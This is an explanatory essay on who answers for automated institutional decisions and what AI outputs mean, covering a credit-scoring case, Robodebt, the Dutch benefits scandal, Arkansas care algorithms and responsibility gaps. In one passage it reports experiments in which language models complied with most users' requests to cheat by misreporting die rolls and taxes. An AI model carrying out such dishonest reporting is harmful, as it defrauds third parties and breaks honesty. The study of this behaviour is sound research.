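# Accountability and meaning when AI systems make decisions that people used to make

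## What is the moral question, and what is the question of meaning?

Banks, courts, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions that employees or officials used to make, such as who gets a loan, how long a prison sentence should be and whether a scan shows a tumour. Ethicists, lawyers and political theorists ask who must answer for these decisions, especially when they go wrong. Philosophers of language and mind ask whether the outputs of the same systems mean anything and, if so, what they mean and what gives them that meaning.

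### Lucie and SmartCredit

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) describe the case of Lucie, who needs a mortgage. She enters her financial history on her bank's website and hands over the passwords to her social media accounts. Within a few minutes, she reads that the bank has turned her down because her credit score is 550, which counts as very poor. No human takes a direct part in the decision. A neural network called SmartCredit (a program made of many small connected calculating units, which adjusts itself to fit examples) produces the score, and another part of the system uses it to reject her application.

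Lucie asks what "550" means. The bank answers that it is a credit score, which represents how creditworthy she is. She then asks what makes it mean that, and the bank has to explain how SmartCredit was made. Its programmers took millions of old credit cases, each with the score a human assessor had given. They ran the cases through the network, measured how far its output was from the assessor's score, and had the network adjust its weights to reduce the error, over and over. The bank adds that with other training data, the same program might have sorted people by political affiliation or identified their favourite films.

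That history plainly helps explain why the number is about credit, but it leaves open exactly what the number means, a question the bank overlooks. The network learned to match assessors' judgments of applicants, and whether those applicants repaid played no part in the scoring. So "550" could be read as a measure of Lucie's creditworthiness or as a prediction of the grade a human assessor would have given her. The two readings conflict wherever the assessors were wrong, for instance if they marked down everyone from one part of town.

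Lucie still wants to know which meaningful considerations led to her score. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and therefore about 150,000 weighted connections. It also shows her the data it holds on her, a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, one of which is the number of people who follow her on Twitter. Lucie points at a unit in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that output means about her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself, and that only the network as a whole is informative. She then asks whether the reason was her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fact that she follows some fans of French film. The bank can show her where each of these facts enters the calculation, but it cannot tell her how the calculation used them.

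Real lenders are in much the same position. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, notes in its White Paper 116 that flexible scoring models often predict better than simpler ones, but that it is hard to explain why a model gave an applicant a particular score, and so hard to justify the score to her. Lenders do have tools for explaining such models after the fact. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* calls these tools powerful but says they need a lot of computing power, rely on approximations, and give only a partial understanding of the model. A bank with these tools could probably tell Lucie more than the bank in the story does, but it could not promise her that the explanation was true.

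### The question that the authors set aside

All of Lucie's questions concern meaning. In their opening chapter, Cappelen and Dever also ask what follows, morally and socially, when AI systems make decisions that accountable humans once made, but they do not pursue the question. In a footnote they call the ethical issues "clearly very important" and say that they will not discuss them, whether the far-off ones or nearer ones such as self-driving cars and racist or sexist bias from skewed data. They also leave out politics and policy. They claim that their own subject is relatively underexplored, and that theories of language and content can help people to understand AI systems and perhaps to improve them.

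They do think meaning matters morally, because understanding why the bank refused her helps Lucie not to see her treatment as capricious. This modest claim has a weakness, because Lucie could stop seeing her treatment as capricious even if it still was. A smooth explanation unrelated to how SmartCredit reached its number would calm her just as well as a true one. If the moral value of understanding goes beyond comfort, the explanation has to be correct and Lucie has to be able to act on it.

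The book also leaves aside whether machines are conscious or could have minds like ours. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes and disputes a bolder view that Cappelen and Dever, who wrote the book, now defend. On this "whole hog" view, ChatGPT means what it says and has beliefs and desires behind its words. Lucie's case doesn't require a claim that strong, because "550" could mean something in the way that a thermometer reading does.

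### The terms

Official usage combines several of the moral terms. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) collects definitions of accountability from regulators and standards bodies. The definition from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, combines a liability to answer for one's conduct, a judgment of blameworthiness and a duty to satisfy an outside overseer. Lucie could get any one of these without the others, so it helps to separate them.

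Lucie's score of 550 is separate from the bank's decision to refuse her, since the bank could have set a lower cutoff and lent to people with that score. She may complain that her score is wrong, or that the score is right but the cutoff is in the wrong place, and different people would have to deal with each complaint. The refusal is an *automated decision* because a system's output determined the outcome without any human judging her case. A decision also counts as automated when the human judgment is only nominal. *Delegation* is the bank's earlier act of letting a system settle a matter that a loan officer had the authority to settle.

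*Accountability* is a relationship between an actor and a forum, where the forum is whoever is entitled to an account of the actor's conduct. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is based on *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens. In Lucie's case, the bank is the obvious actor, and the forum might be a regulator or a court. Lucie also has a claim to be part of the forum if *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) is right that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, belong there.

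In the story as told, anyone who owes Lucie an account is a person or an organisation, so SmartCredit is not the actor. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) points out that a forum often delegates power to an agent and then holds the agent to account. The bank has delegated power to SmartCredit but cannot hold it to account, since nobody can call in a network and ask it to defend itself. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) finds that people generally cannot question present AI or discuss its actions with it, let alone sanction it, and looks for ways to change that.

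Under *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, the bank is accountable only if all five of these elements are present: an actor, a forum, standards for judging the conduct, a process for hearing the explanation, and implications that follow. A help line that reads Lucie her score would fail this test, because the clerk applies no standard and nothing happens to the bank whatever Lucie says. She needs at least some means of *contestation*, which is challenging a decision before someone with the power to change it.

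Accountability can also fail in a subtler way. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) considers software that serves a goal of its designer, while the public can demand answers only from the office that uses it. The public then gets an answer in form only. If Lucie's bank had bought SmartCredit from a company that tuned it for its own purposes, the bank might answer her letters promptly and in good faith and still be unable to tell her what mattered.

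*Moral responsibility* is a different relation. A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome when her relation to it makes it fitting to praise her, blame her or demand her reasons. This requires no forum, so the manager who switched SmartCredit on may be responsible for the refusal of Lucie's loan although nobody is entitled to summon him. Conversely, a chief executive may have to account to a regulator for an error that she did nothing to cause. Within moral responsibility, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates answerability, the obligation to give one's justifying reasons, from blameworthiness (also called *culpability*). Someone who has to answer can offer a justification, which denies that the conduct was faulty, for example by showing that Lucie's debts made the loan unwise. Or he can offer an excuse, which admits the fault but denies that he is to blame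 for it, for example because the score was wrong through a data error that no reasonable check would have caught. If he has neither, he is open to blame.

*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right, and it can exist without moral fault. The bank might owe Lucie money for the data error, although nobody was to blame for it. In other cases, someone may seem to deserve blame for a harm, or to owe an answer for it, although no one meets the conditions for either. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap* and disagree about whether it ever occurs.

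The question of meaning involves three terms. *Content* is what an output is about and how it represents that thing. If the bank is right, "550" is about Lucie and means that she is a poor credit risk. *Metasemantics* is the study of what gives a sign or output its content, and Lucie is doing metasemantics when she asks why a number on a screen should be an assessment of her at all. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand what a system's outputs and inner states represent and why it produced them. The bank claims to know the content of the score but admits that it cannot interpret the steps behind it. One can fairly ask whether that position is coherent, and Lucie is reasonable to be sceptical that thousands of meaningless sums can add up to a verdict on her.

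### How the two questions differ

The moral question is what the bank, its managers and perhaps SmartCredit's makers owe Lucie now that no loan officer has looked at her file. The question of meaning is how the sign "550" comes to be connected with Lucie and her prospects of repaying.

An investigator of the moral question would ask who chose SmartCredit, who set the cut-off, what they knew of its errors, and whether anyone at the bank can reverse a refusal. She would also need an argument about what lenders owe to applicants, which she would not find in any file. An investigator of the question of meaning would ask for the training cases and the error measure, check whether scores rise and fall with actual repayment, and watch what the bank's staff do with them. These facts can support different answers, as they do when assessors were biased, so she would also need a theory of which facts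 determine content. Cappelen and Dever favour facts outside the system, such as its causal history, while other philosophers favour other facts.

Some of the evidence is useful to both investigators. The training data bear on what the score tracks, and the person who chose them may have to answer for that choice. But the investigators would use the evidence to answer different questions, and one might finish before the other. Suppose a human assessor wrote "550, poor risk" in Lucie's file in the ordinary way, and the bank throws her letters in the bin. The meaning is clear, but the accountability is missing. Now suppose the bank's president signs every refusal, hears every appeal and compensates everyone the bank wrongly turns away, while nobody has a settled view of what SmartCredit's numbers stand for. This case is harder to judge, since one may doubt that the president can justify a refusal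 when she cannot say what the score means.

The two questions also differ in who could answer them. A legislature can settle part of the moral question by passing a law that makes the bank answerable to Lucie and sets the forum and penalties, but it cannot legislate a link between "550" and her actual prospects of repaying. The bank may define the score however it likes in its brochure, but engineers and statisticians have to find out whether the network's number meets that definition, and philosophers have to say what meeting it requires. No profession has comparable authority on what Lucie deserves. She is an authority on how the refusal affects her, and courts are authorities on what the law gives her. Moral philosophers can test the arguments but are not entitled to impose the result.

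### Three things that weighing could mean

People usually weigh goods or reasons, so it is not obvious what it would mean to weigh one question against another. Someone who proposes doing so could have at least three things in mind.

He may be asking which question deserves attention first, given that researchers, money and regulators' time are scarce. The answer would depend on how many people are in Lucie's position, how badly off it leaves them, and how much difference further work on either question would make. It would also depend on how neglected each question is, which is Cappelen and Dever's reason for recommending their own subject. Someone could agree with them about neglect and still think that a financial regulator should not spend time on metasemantics.

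Or he may be asking whether one question must be settled before the other. In their last chapter, Cappelen and Dever hold that Lucie is entitled to a reason that justifies the refusal, and that there are no reasons without content. This suggests that the question of meaning comes first, at least for the part of accountability that consists in justifying decisions. How strongly it suggests this depends on what settling the question of meaning involves. The bank may need to know only that "550" means a poor credit risk, or it may also need to know what makes "550" mean that. The second requirement is much more demanding, since people gave one another reasons for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of reference.

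The last possibility is a trade-off, since a real decision may require giving up some of one good to get more of another. Monotonicity constraints, a technique IE University describes, are a small example. A lender can build a model so that a higher income never raises the predicted risk of default, whereas an unconstrained model may find patterns that break this rule. The constrained model is easier to explain and defend. If the unconstrained model made fewer mistakes, more people like Lucie would get their houses, but those the bank refused would find it harder to learn why. The bank has to choose a model by some date, even if the philosophical questions are unsettled, and in choosing it weighs accuracy against understanding. The moral question and the question of meaning do not compete in this way, because finding out what "550" means does not make it harder to answer who must account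 for the refusal.

A position on one of these matters doesn't commit anyone to a position on the others. Someone could hold that meaning comes first in order, that accountability should still get most of the money, and that Lucie's bank should use the more accurate model even though fewer people can understand it.

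## What happens when institutions hand decisions to automated systems?

Governments have delegated decisions to software, and judges and parliamentary inquiries have since pieced together what happened. The best-documented cases are an Australian scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, the Dutch tax office's pursuit of parents who received childcare benefit, and a formula for allocating home care in Arkansas. In all three, people lost money or help that they needed. It is harder to say how much of this loss was caused by delegation, since an office with a bad rule can do a great deal of damage without a computer.

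### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits with a system popularly known as Robodebt. It involved no machine learning. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved a settlement with the people affected, describes how it worked. The system took the income the tax office had on record for each person and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period under review. It then compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight to Centrelink, the welfare agency. If the averaged income was high enough to have reduced the benefit, the government claimed that the person owed it money.

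Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a financial year, then lost her job, lived on benefits for the second half and correctly declared that she was earning nothing. If her employer had reported only the total for the year, the system would divide it by 26 and assume she had earned A$500 every fortnight. She would seem to have hidden that income while on benefits, and she would get a bill for money she had been entitled to. The law tied benefits to actual income in each fortnight, so averaging was reliable only for people with steady pay, which many people on benefits don't have.

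Comparing the two sets of records predated Robodebt. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission (a public inquiry) into the scheme, describes the earlier practice in an overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with mismatches a year, the ones that showed the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed payment records. Under Robodebt, the department set out to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little human involvement as possible. People had to go online and explain the mismatch. If they didn't, the system averaged their income, raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty. Some people confirmed the annual figure online because it was correct,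 but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it and bill them.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia, and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the royal commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, and that Holmes was confident there had been other such tragedies.

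The government took years to correct the scheme, although lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014, before it began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, recounts that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. Holmes found that bodies meant to check the government, including the ombudsman and the appeals tribunal, had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme.

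The state was held to account before any individual was. It promised to withdraw the debts and refund what it had taken, and in the 2021 settlement it agreed, without admitting liability, to pay a further A$112 million to about 394,000 people, an average of less than A$300 each. The judge thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and he called it a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. Two years later the royal commission, which had far more evidence, reported dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In a sealed chapter, it recommended that the authorities consider individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. The New Daily (2023) reported that their names remained secret, so people who had been refunded for false debts still could not learn whom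 the commission thought culpable.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It stopped their childcare benefit and ordered them to repay all they had ever received, sometimes over very small mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It also treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

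People disagree about how much the software contributed to the false accusations. In an opinion article, Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, two former officials who work on technology policy, blame a self-learning system. A witness at a parliamentary hearing, quoted by NL Times, said the opposite: "They were not automated decisions. Someone purposefully made that decision." Both accounts may contain some truth. Software can flag a parent as a risk, based on her nationality and other details, and an official can then decide that she is a fraudster. If that happened, officials made all the decisions, and the software influenced whom they looked at. Such a flag means at most that an application has features the tax office associates with fraud, not that the parent cheated.

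The consequences for a family could be extreme. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes how the tax office ordered a mother, Gerda, to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. As she and her husband fell behind, the fines rose from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care. The same article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while another DutchNews.nl article from the same month gives a figure of more than 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of these children would have stayed at home if the tax office had not pursued their parents.

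The national ombudsman had published warnings about harsh anti-fraud policy since 2010, but a parliamentary committee did not report until December 2020, in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). The committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, according to DutchNews.nl (2020). Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government eventually resigned over the affair. A second inquiry went further and concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. By early 2024, only 30 of the 722 families who had asked for help had won more time with their children, and in 23 cases the children were back home. The cabinet's resignation was a serious consequence,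 which Bovens's definition of accountability allows for, but Gerda could not have learned from it who had decided that she was a fraud.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas used to let nurses decide how many hours of help at home a disabled person should get under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. In January 2016 the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the algorithm determined the hours from a standard assessment that the department had used since 2013 only to decide who was eligible. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would adopt an "objective tool".

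A year later, seven recipients with low incomes and profound physical disabilities sued. They alleged that the change had cut their care by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). That average covers only the plaintiffs' hours, not those of everyone in the programme. In November 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in the plaintiffs' favour.

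In May 2018 a county judge barred the department from using the algorithm because the department had not given the public adequate notice (Associated Press, 2018). By then the algorithm had been allocating hours to about 8,000 people for more than two years. Within days the department responded with an emergency rule that would have let it keep using the algorithm. The judge suspended the rule and found the department in contempt of court. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019 by five votes to two, ruling that the emergency rule complied with the judge's order. So the department had to answer to a court, but mainly for how it had introduced the algorithm. It could comply by announcing the rule properly, without telling a recipient why 20 hours a week were enough for her.

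### What delegation added to the bad rules

One way to find out what delegation contributed is to imagine people applying the same rules by hand. Clerks who divided a year's income by 26 would have produced the same false debts. The Dutch policy of reclaiming everything would have ruined parents even if an official had picked them at random. If Arkansas had ordered its nurses to allocate fewer hours, its disabled residents would still have gone without help. Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher in Adelaide, takes roughly this view. In GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, he says Robodebt used no AI and was ordinary human decision-making "applied at scale".

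He is right about the technology, and right that people chose the rule. But *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, published by IDM, quotes the royal commission as also finding that automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm. The two claims are compatible, because people decided to remove the compliance officers, and their removal had its own effects.

The most obvious of these was scale. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have taken more than 43 years to review the 866,857 mismatches. According to Information Age, the department hoped to make as many interventions in a week as it used to make in a year. Slow work is expensive, but it gives people in the first few hundred cases time to complain before the error reaches everyone else. The Australian Academy of the Humanities similarly says that staff following the same procedures would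 have made the same miscalculations more slowly, and perhaps with more room for people to contest them. Human decisions may not always provide that room. If the witness at the Dutch hearing is right, officials there did decide the cases, and the parents were still powerless to fight back.

Delegation also shifted the burden of proof. Compliance officers had looked for evidence that a debt existed, but under Robodebt recipients had to show that it didn't, sometimes for income they had earned five years before. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could expect to bill most people by averaging. The projected savings depended on not paying staff to gather evidence in hundreds of thousands of cases, and software made it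 possible to act without them, although a government could put the same burden on people by letter without computers. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

An official who cannot explain a decision poses a different problem from one who will not, and the remedies differ too. The Robodebt rule fits into a sentence, and any official who knew it could have explained it to the student with the A$13,000, but the letters left it out. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh maintain that not even the creators of the Arkansas algorithm could fully explain how it worked. If so, its recipients were in Lucie's position, although the order that stopped the algorithm in 2018 did not depend on that claim. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain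 language, publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and offer a clear path to review. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. If Australia had done all this in 2015, somebody would probably have spotted the averaging within weeks. Publication would help Lucie less, because her bank has already shown her the network and her data.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that the discretion front-line staff lose moves to those who design and authorise the system. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) adds that a person who reviews the system's outputs may see none of the choices that shaped them. Arkansas fits his description, because discretion moved from nurses into a formula and could not easily be returned. When the state considered going back to nurses' judgment, a federal official replied that her agency would not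 approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

Critics often add that discretion passes to private software suppliers, who can withhold their methods as trade secrets. This is a real danger, and American patients have made similar complaints about nH Predict, a commercial program that estimates how long they will need care. But Robodebt is not an example of it, because the department's own employees conceived the scheme and ministers approved it.

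### Cheating through a machine

Delegation may also change the behaviour of the people who delegate. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first, 597 people each saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point reported, so a report of all sixes would earn 60 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

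| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person, without a machine | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people did the same task, but those assigned to a machine could choose to report for themselves. About half handed the task over, and they cheated at about the same rates.

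Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether each method makes a person ask for a lie explicitly. Someone writing rules has to state that a roll of one should be reported as a six. Someone turning a dial towards profit never has to mention a lie, and can tell themselves they didn't ask for one. The dial may exaggerate the effect a little, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a casual turn would count as cheating. However, the main results held when the researchers measured how much the reports were inflated instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

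In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents, and there was no clear sign that they asked the machines to cheat more. But when participants asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests across this task and a similar one about paying tax, even though refusing cost them money. In the tax task the machines complied less often, about 60 per cent of the time. The most reliable remedy was to end the user's instructions with an explicit ban on the particular kind of misreporting. A general reminder about fairness was much less effective for most of the models. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to how systems behave in late 2026, but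 the models' age does not affect the findings about the people giving the instructions.

It is unclear how far this applies to a government department. Participants kept their winnings, but officials do not keep the public money they save. Robodebt also used a written rule, and participants cheated least when they gave the machine written rules. Yet the royal commission was struck by the lengths to which public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". A minister who asks for savings without asking how to achieve them is somewhat like the person at the dial, with public servants in place of the machine.

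Other experiments suggest that the effects of delegation depend heavily on the setting. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation can make people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. It also cites earlier work in which people tended to choose human agents who would give the least to others, so delegating to people carries moral risks too. *Hiding Behind Machines*, an experiment in which people could delegate a logic task to a person or an equally capable algorithm, suggests that artificial agents may help people evade punishment when something goes wrong.

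### The United Arab Emirates' plan

On 23 April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to "agentic" AI within two years. Agentic systems pursue a goal by taking a series of actions, such as checking a file and then issuing a permit. The Dubai Media Office describes the project as a redesign of government policies and procedures around what AI can do. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026) names Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed as the project's leader. The systems would execute decisions in real time "without human intervention", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*. Someone who runs an office this way sets a goal and leaves the steps to the system, which resembles the dial more than the written rule.

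Work since then has been mostly preparation. On 18 May the Cabinet approved a first list of federal services to convert, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to the Dubai Media Office. Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026) reports that more than 100 officials met on 9 August to start the strategic part of the project, under the principle "human leads, AI enables". That principle is hard to reconcile with the April wording, unless it means that humans set the goals and agents decide the cases. A resident whose permit an agent refused would then still have received an automated decision.

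No other national plan of this size seems to exist. Within the Emirates, Abu Dhabi aims to have a fully AI-enabled government by 2027, according to Emirates Insight. American governments have adopted AI piecemeal. Santoro's examples include risk scores that help screen child welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and traffic signals in Los Angeles and New York.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the Emirati plan reckless. They note that each earlier scandal involved one system in one agency, and they object that the government intends to judge ministries by how quickly they adopt AI. Their examples are weaker evidence than they suppose of how well AI agents would decide, because Robodebt used arithmetic that anyone could do on paper and officials may have made the Dutch decisions themselves. The examples are better evidence of what happens after a bad decision when an agency has removed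 the staff who might have noticed it. An agency that adopts capable agents and keeps no one to hear complaints could fail in the same way, though perhaps less often.

### Speed, consistency and cost

The Emirati government promises faster and more responsive services. Experts interviewed for *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) expect speed and predictability to give the country an economic advantage. These are forecasts, which can be partly checked against the older cases.

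Robodebt was fast, but the extra speed achieved little. Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each year, and the royal commission thought these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. Robodebt sped up work on the remaining cases, where a mismatch was less likely to mean an overpayment. Speed would be more useful in a service such as licence renewal, where most applicants qualify and the main harm is the wait.

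The federal agency wanted Arkansas to use an algorithm for the sake of consistency, which is a respectable reason. A formula will give the same patient the same hours of care each time, whereas two nurses may not. But a formula is consistent only about the facts it takes in. Robodebt treated two people with the same annual income alike, even if one had earned it steadily and the other had earned it all before she claimed benefits, although the law entitled them to different amounts. Software makes more uniform mistakes than officials do, but whether it makes fewer depends on the task.

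The evidence on cost is the most precise. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it through the scheme. In the Australian Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister reads out the royal commission's final estimate that the government spent about A$971 million running the scheme and winding it back, and was about A$565 million worse off after the savings. Some of that loss came from having to undo an unlawful rule, so a lawful system might have done better. But it would have needed evidence of people's earnings in each fortnight, and the government had planned to save money by no longer paying officers to collect that evidence.

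## Can a decision be left with no one responsible for it?

The Robodebt royal commission identified people it wanted the authorities to consider prosecuting, though it kept their names secret. Some philosophers think that AI can produce a stranger case, in which nobody deserves the blame, so an investigator could read every document and question every witness without finding a culprit.

### The argument for a gap

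Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument for this possibility in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It concerns machines that go on learning from their surroundings, so that even their makers cannot say what they will do next. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, restate its core, which is that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. With one more premise, about the machine itself, the argument is:

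1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough knowledge of what would happen and enough control over it.
2. No human has enough of either over what a learning system does.
3. The system cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. So no one is responsible for what the system does.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

In *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), Da Silva quotes one of Matthias's examples, a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images of biopsy samples. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took much less care over false alarms, which can badly harm healthy patients financially and emotionally. Nobody wrote the rule that misreads a healthy patient's cells, because the system learned it from examples. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using learning machines or give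 up holding people responsible for what the machines do.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers can say that they built it to choose its own targets and could not foresee this choice. The officer who launched it did not pick the target, and nobody can punish an aircraft in a way that matters to it. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias's argument requires only that harms can occur for which no one is responsible, while Sparrow's also requires that such harms are unacceptable.

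A harm that is no one's fault doesn't always leave a responsibility gap. When a storm destroys a house, the owner may want someone to blame, but nobody thinks anyone has to be responsible. Under Johannes Himmelreich's 2019 definition, as Da Silva reports it, a gap exists when something that can act only in a minimal sense does a thing, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. SmartCredit could meet these conditions. A human assessor who marked Lucie down for following fans of French film would have been responsible for a bad judgment, so if SmartCredit did it and nobody at the bank or the software company is responsible, there is a gap.

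Da Silva adds that a responsibility gap can be a matter of degree. Several people may each bear a little responsibility for a disaster, and the total may still be less than the disaster seems to call for. This makes the idea more realistic but harder to test, since it relies on an intuition about how much responsibility is due. That intuition can be wrong, as when a grieving family feels that someone must be punished even though nobody deserves it.

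### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has treated several losses as one, and they distinguish four.

Matthias's argument concerns the *culpability gap*. One example is a crash involving a self-driving car. The driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers, the other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that license drivers and set standards all had some part in it. With so many involved, none can see what all the others are doing, and the car is hard to predict because its software keeps learning. Each may therefore have a legitimate excuse, even if the crash was avoidable.

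In a *moral accountability gap*, people become less able to give one another reasons, whether or not anyone has done wrong. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell her patient why she reached her diagnosis. This is partly because even the designers of such a system often cannot say how it separates the sick from the healthy, and partly because companies keep the workings of their products secret from the doctors who use them.

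The *public accountability gap* affects citizens who want an explanation from the state. Private contractors who ran benefit systems for some American states could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes. One cause of the gap is the shift of discretion to system designers, which Santoro also describes. Another is that agencies pass data to one another until a citizen with a wrong record cannot tell where to complain. These problems do not require machine learning, and Robodebt had much the same effect using simple division.

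An *active responsibility gap* arises before anything has gone wrong, when people do not see or do not fulfil their duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company whose education and industry culture have led her to believe that she benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that protecting privacy is not her job. Others, such as soldiers whose superiors press them to use a new weapon unlawfully, know their duty but lack the training or courage to fulfil it.

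Da Silva thinks the shared name is confusing, because these problems have different causes and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. He has a point. If the bank explained Lucie's score to her, she would know the reason for it but still have no one to blame. If it trained its managers better, it might prevent future errors, but the one in her case has already happened. Neither step would show whether Matthias was right about culpability.

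### Operators, designers and the organisations that deploy

The obvious person to blame is the operator, who uses the system's output. A pathologist who ran the cancer software on a kind of tissue it was not made for would be at fault in the ordinary way. But Premise 2 seems true of a pathologist who used it as instructed and saw nothing odd in the result. She might have caught the error by examining every slide herself, but then the hospital would have gained little from the software.

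It is less clearly true of the designers, even in Matthias's own example. They knew that the system would misread some patients' cells, because they had chosen to accept false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, and they could have estimated how many by testing it. They could not have known that this patient would be one of them, but a man who drops bricks from a bridge over a busy road doesn't know whom he will hit either. Unlike his choice, theirs may well have been right, since a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. If it was, they have a justification to give the patient when she asks for one. If knowing the kind of error and its rate is enough for responsibility, premise 2 is too strong and holds only for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed.

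The organisation that deploys the system usually has the most knowledge and control. A bank decides what SmartCredit is for, sees all its applicants' complaints and can switch the system off. So one could quickly reply to Matthias that deploying a machine nobody can predict is itself culpable. If that were always so, premise 2 would undermine his conclusion, because the less anyone knew about the machine, the more reckless it would be to use it.

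But deploying a system is culpable only if doing so is unreasonable. The cancer software might outperform human pathologists, and the hospital might have tested it, monitored it and warned patients about false alarms. It would then be strange to call the hospital reckless, because patients would have died if it had refused the software. If the software then fails in a way nobody could have anticipated, the hospital is not to blame. The reply therefore applies to careless organisations but doesn't cover harms that follow from careful decisions.

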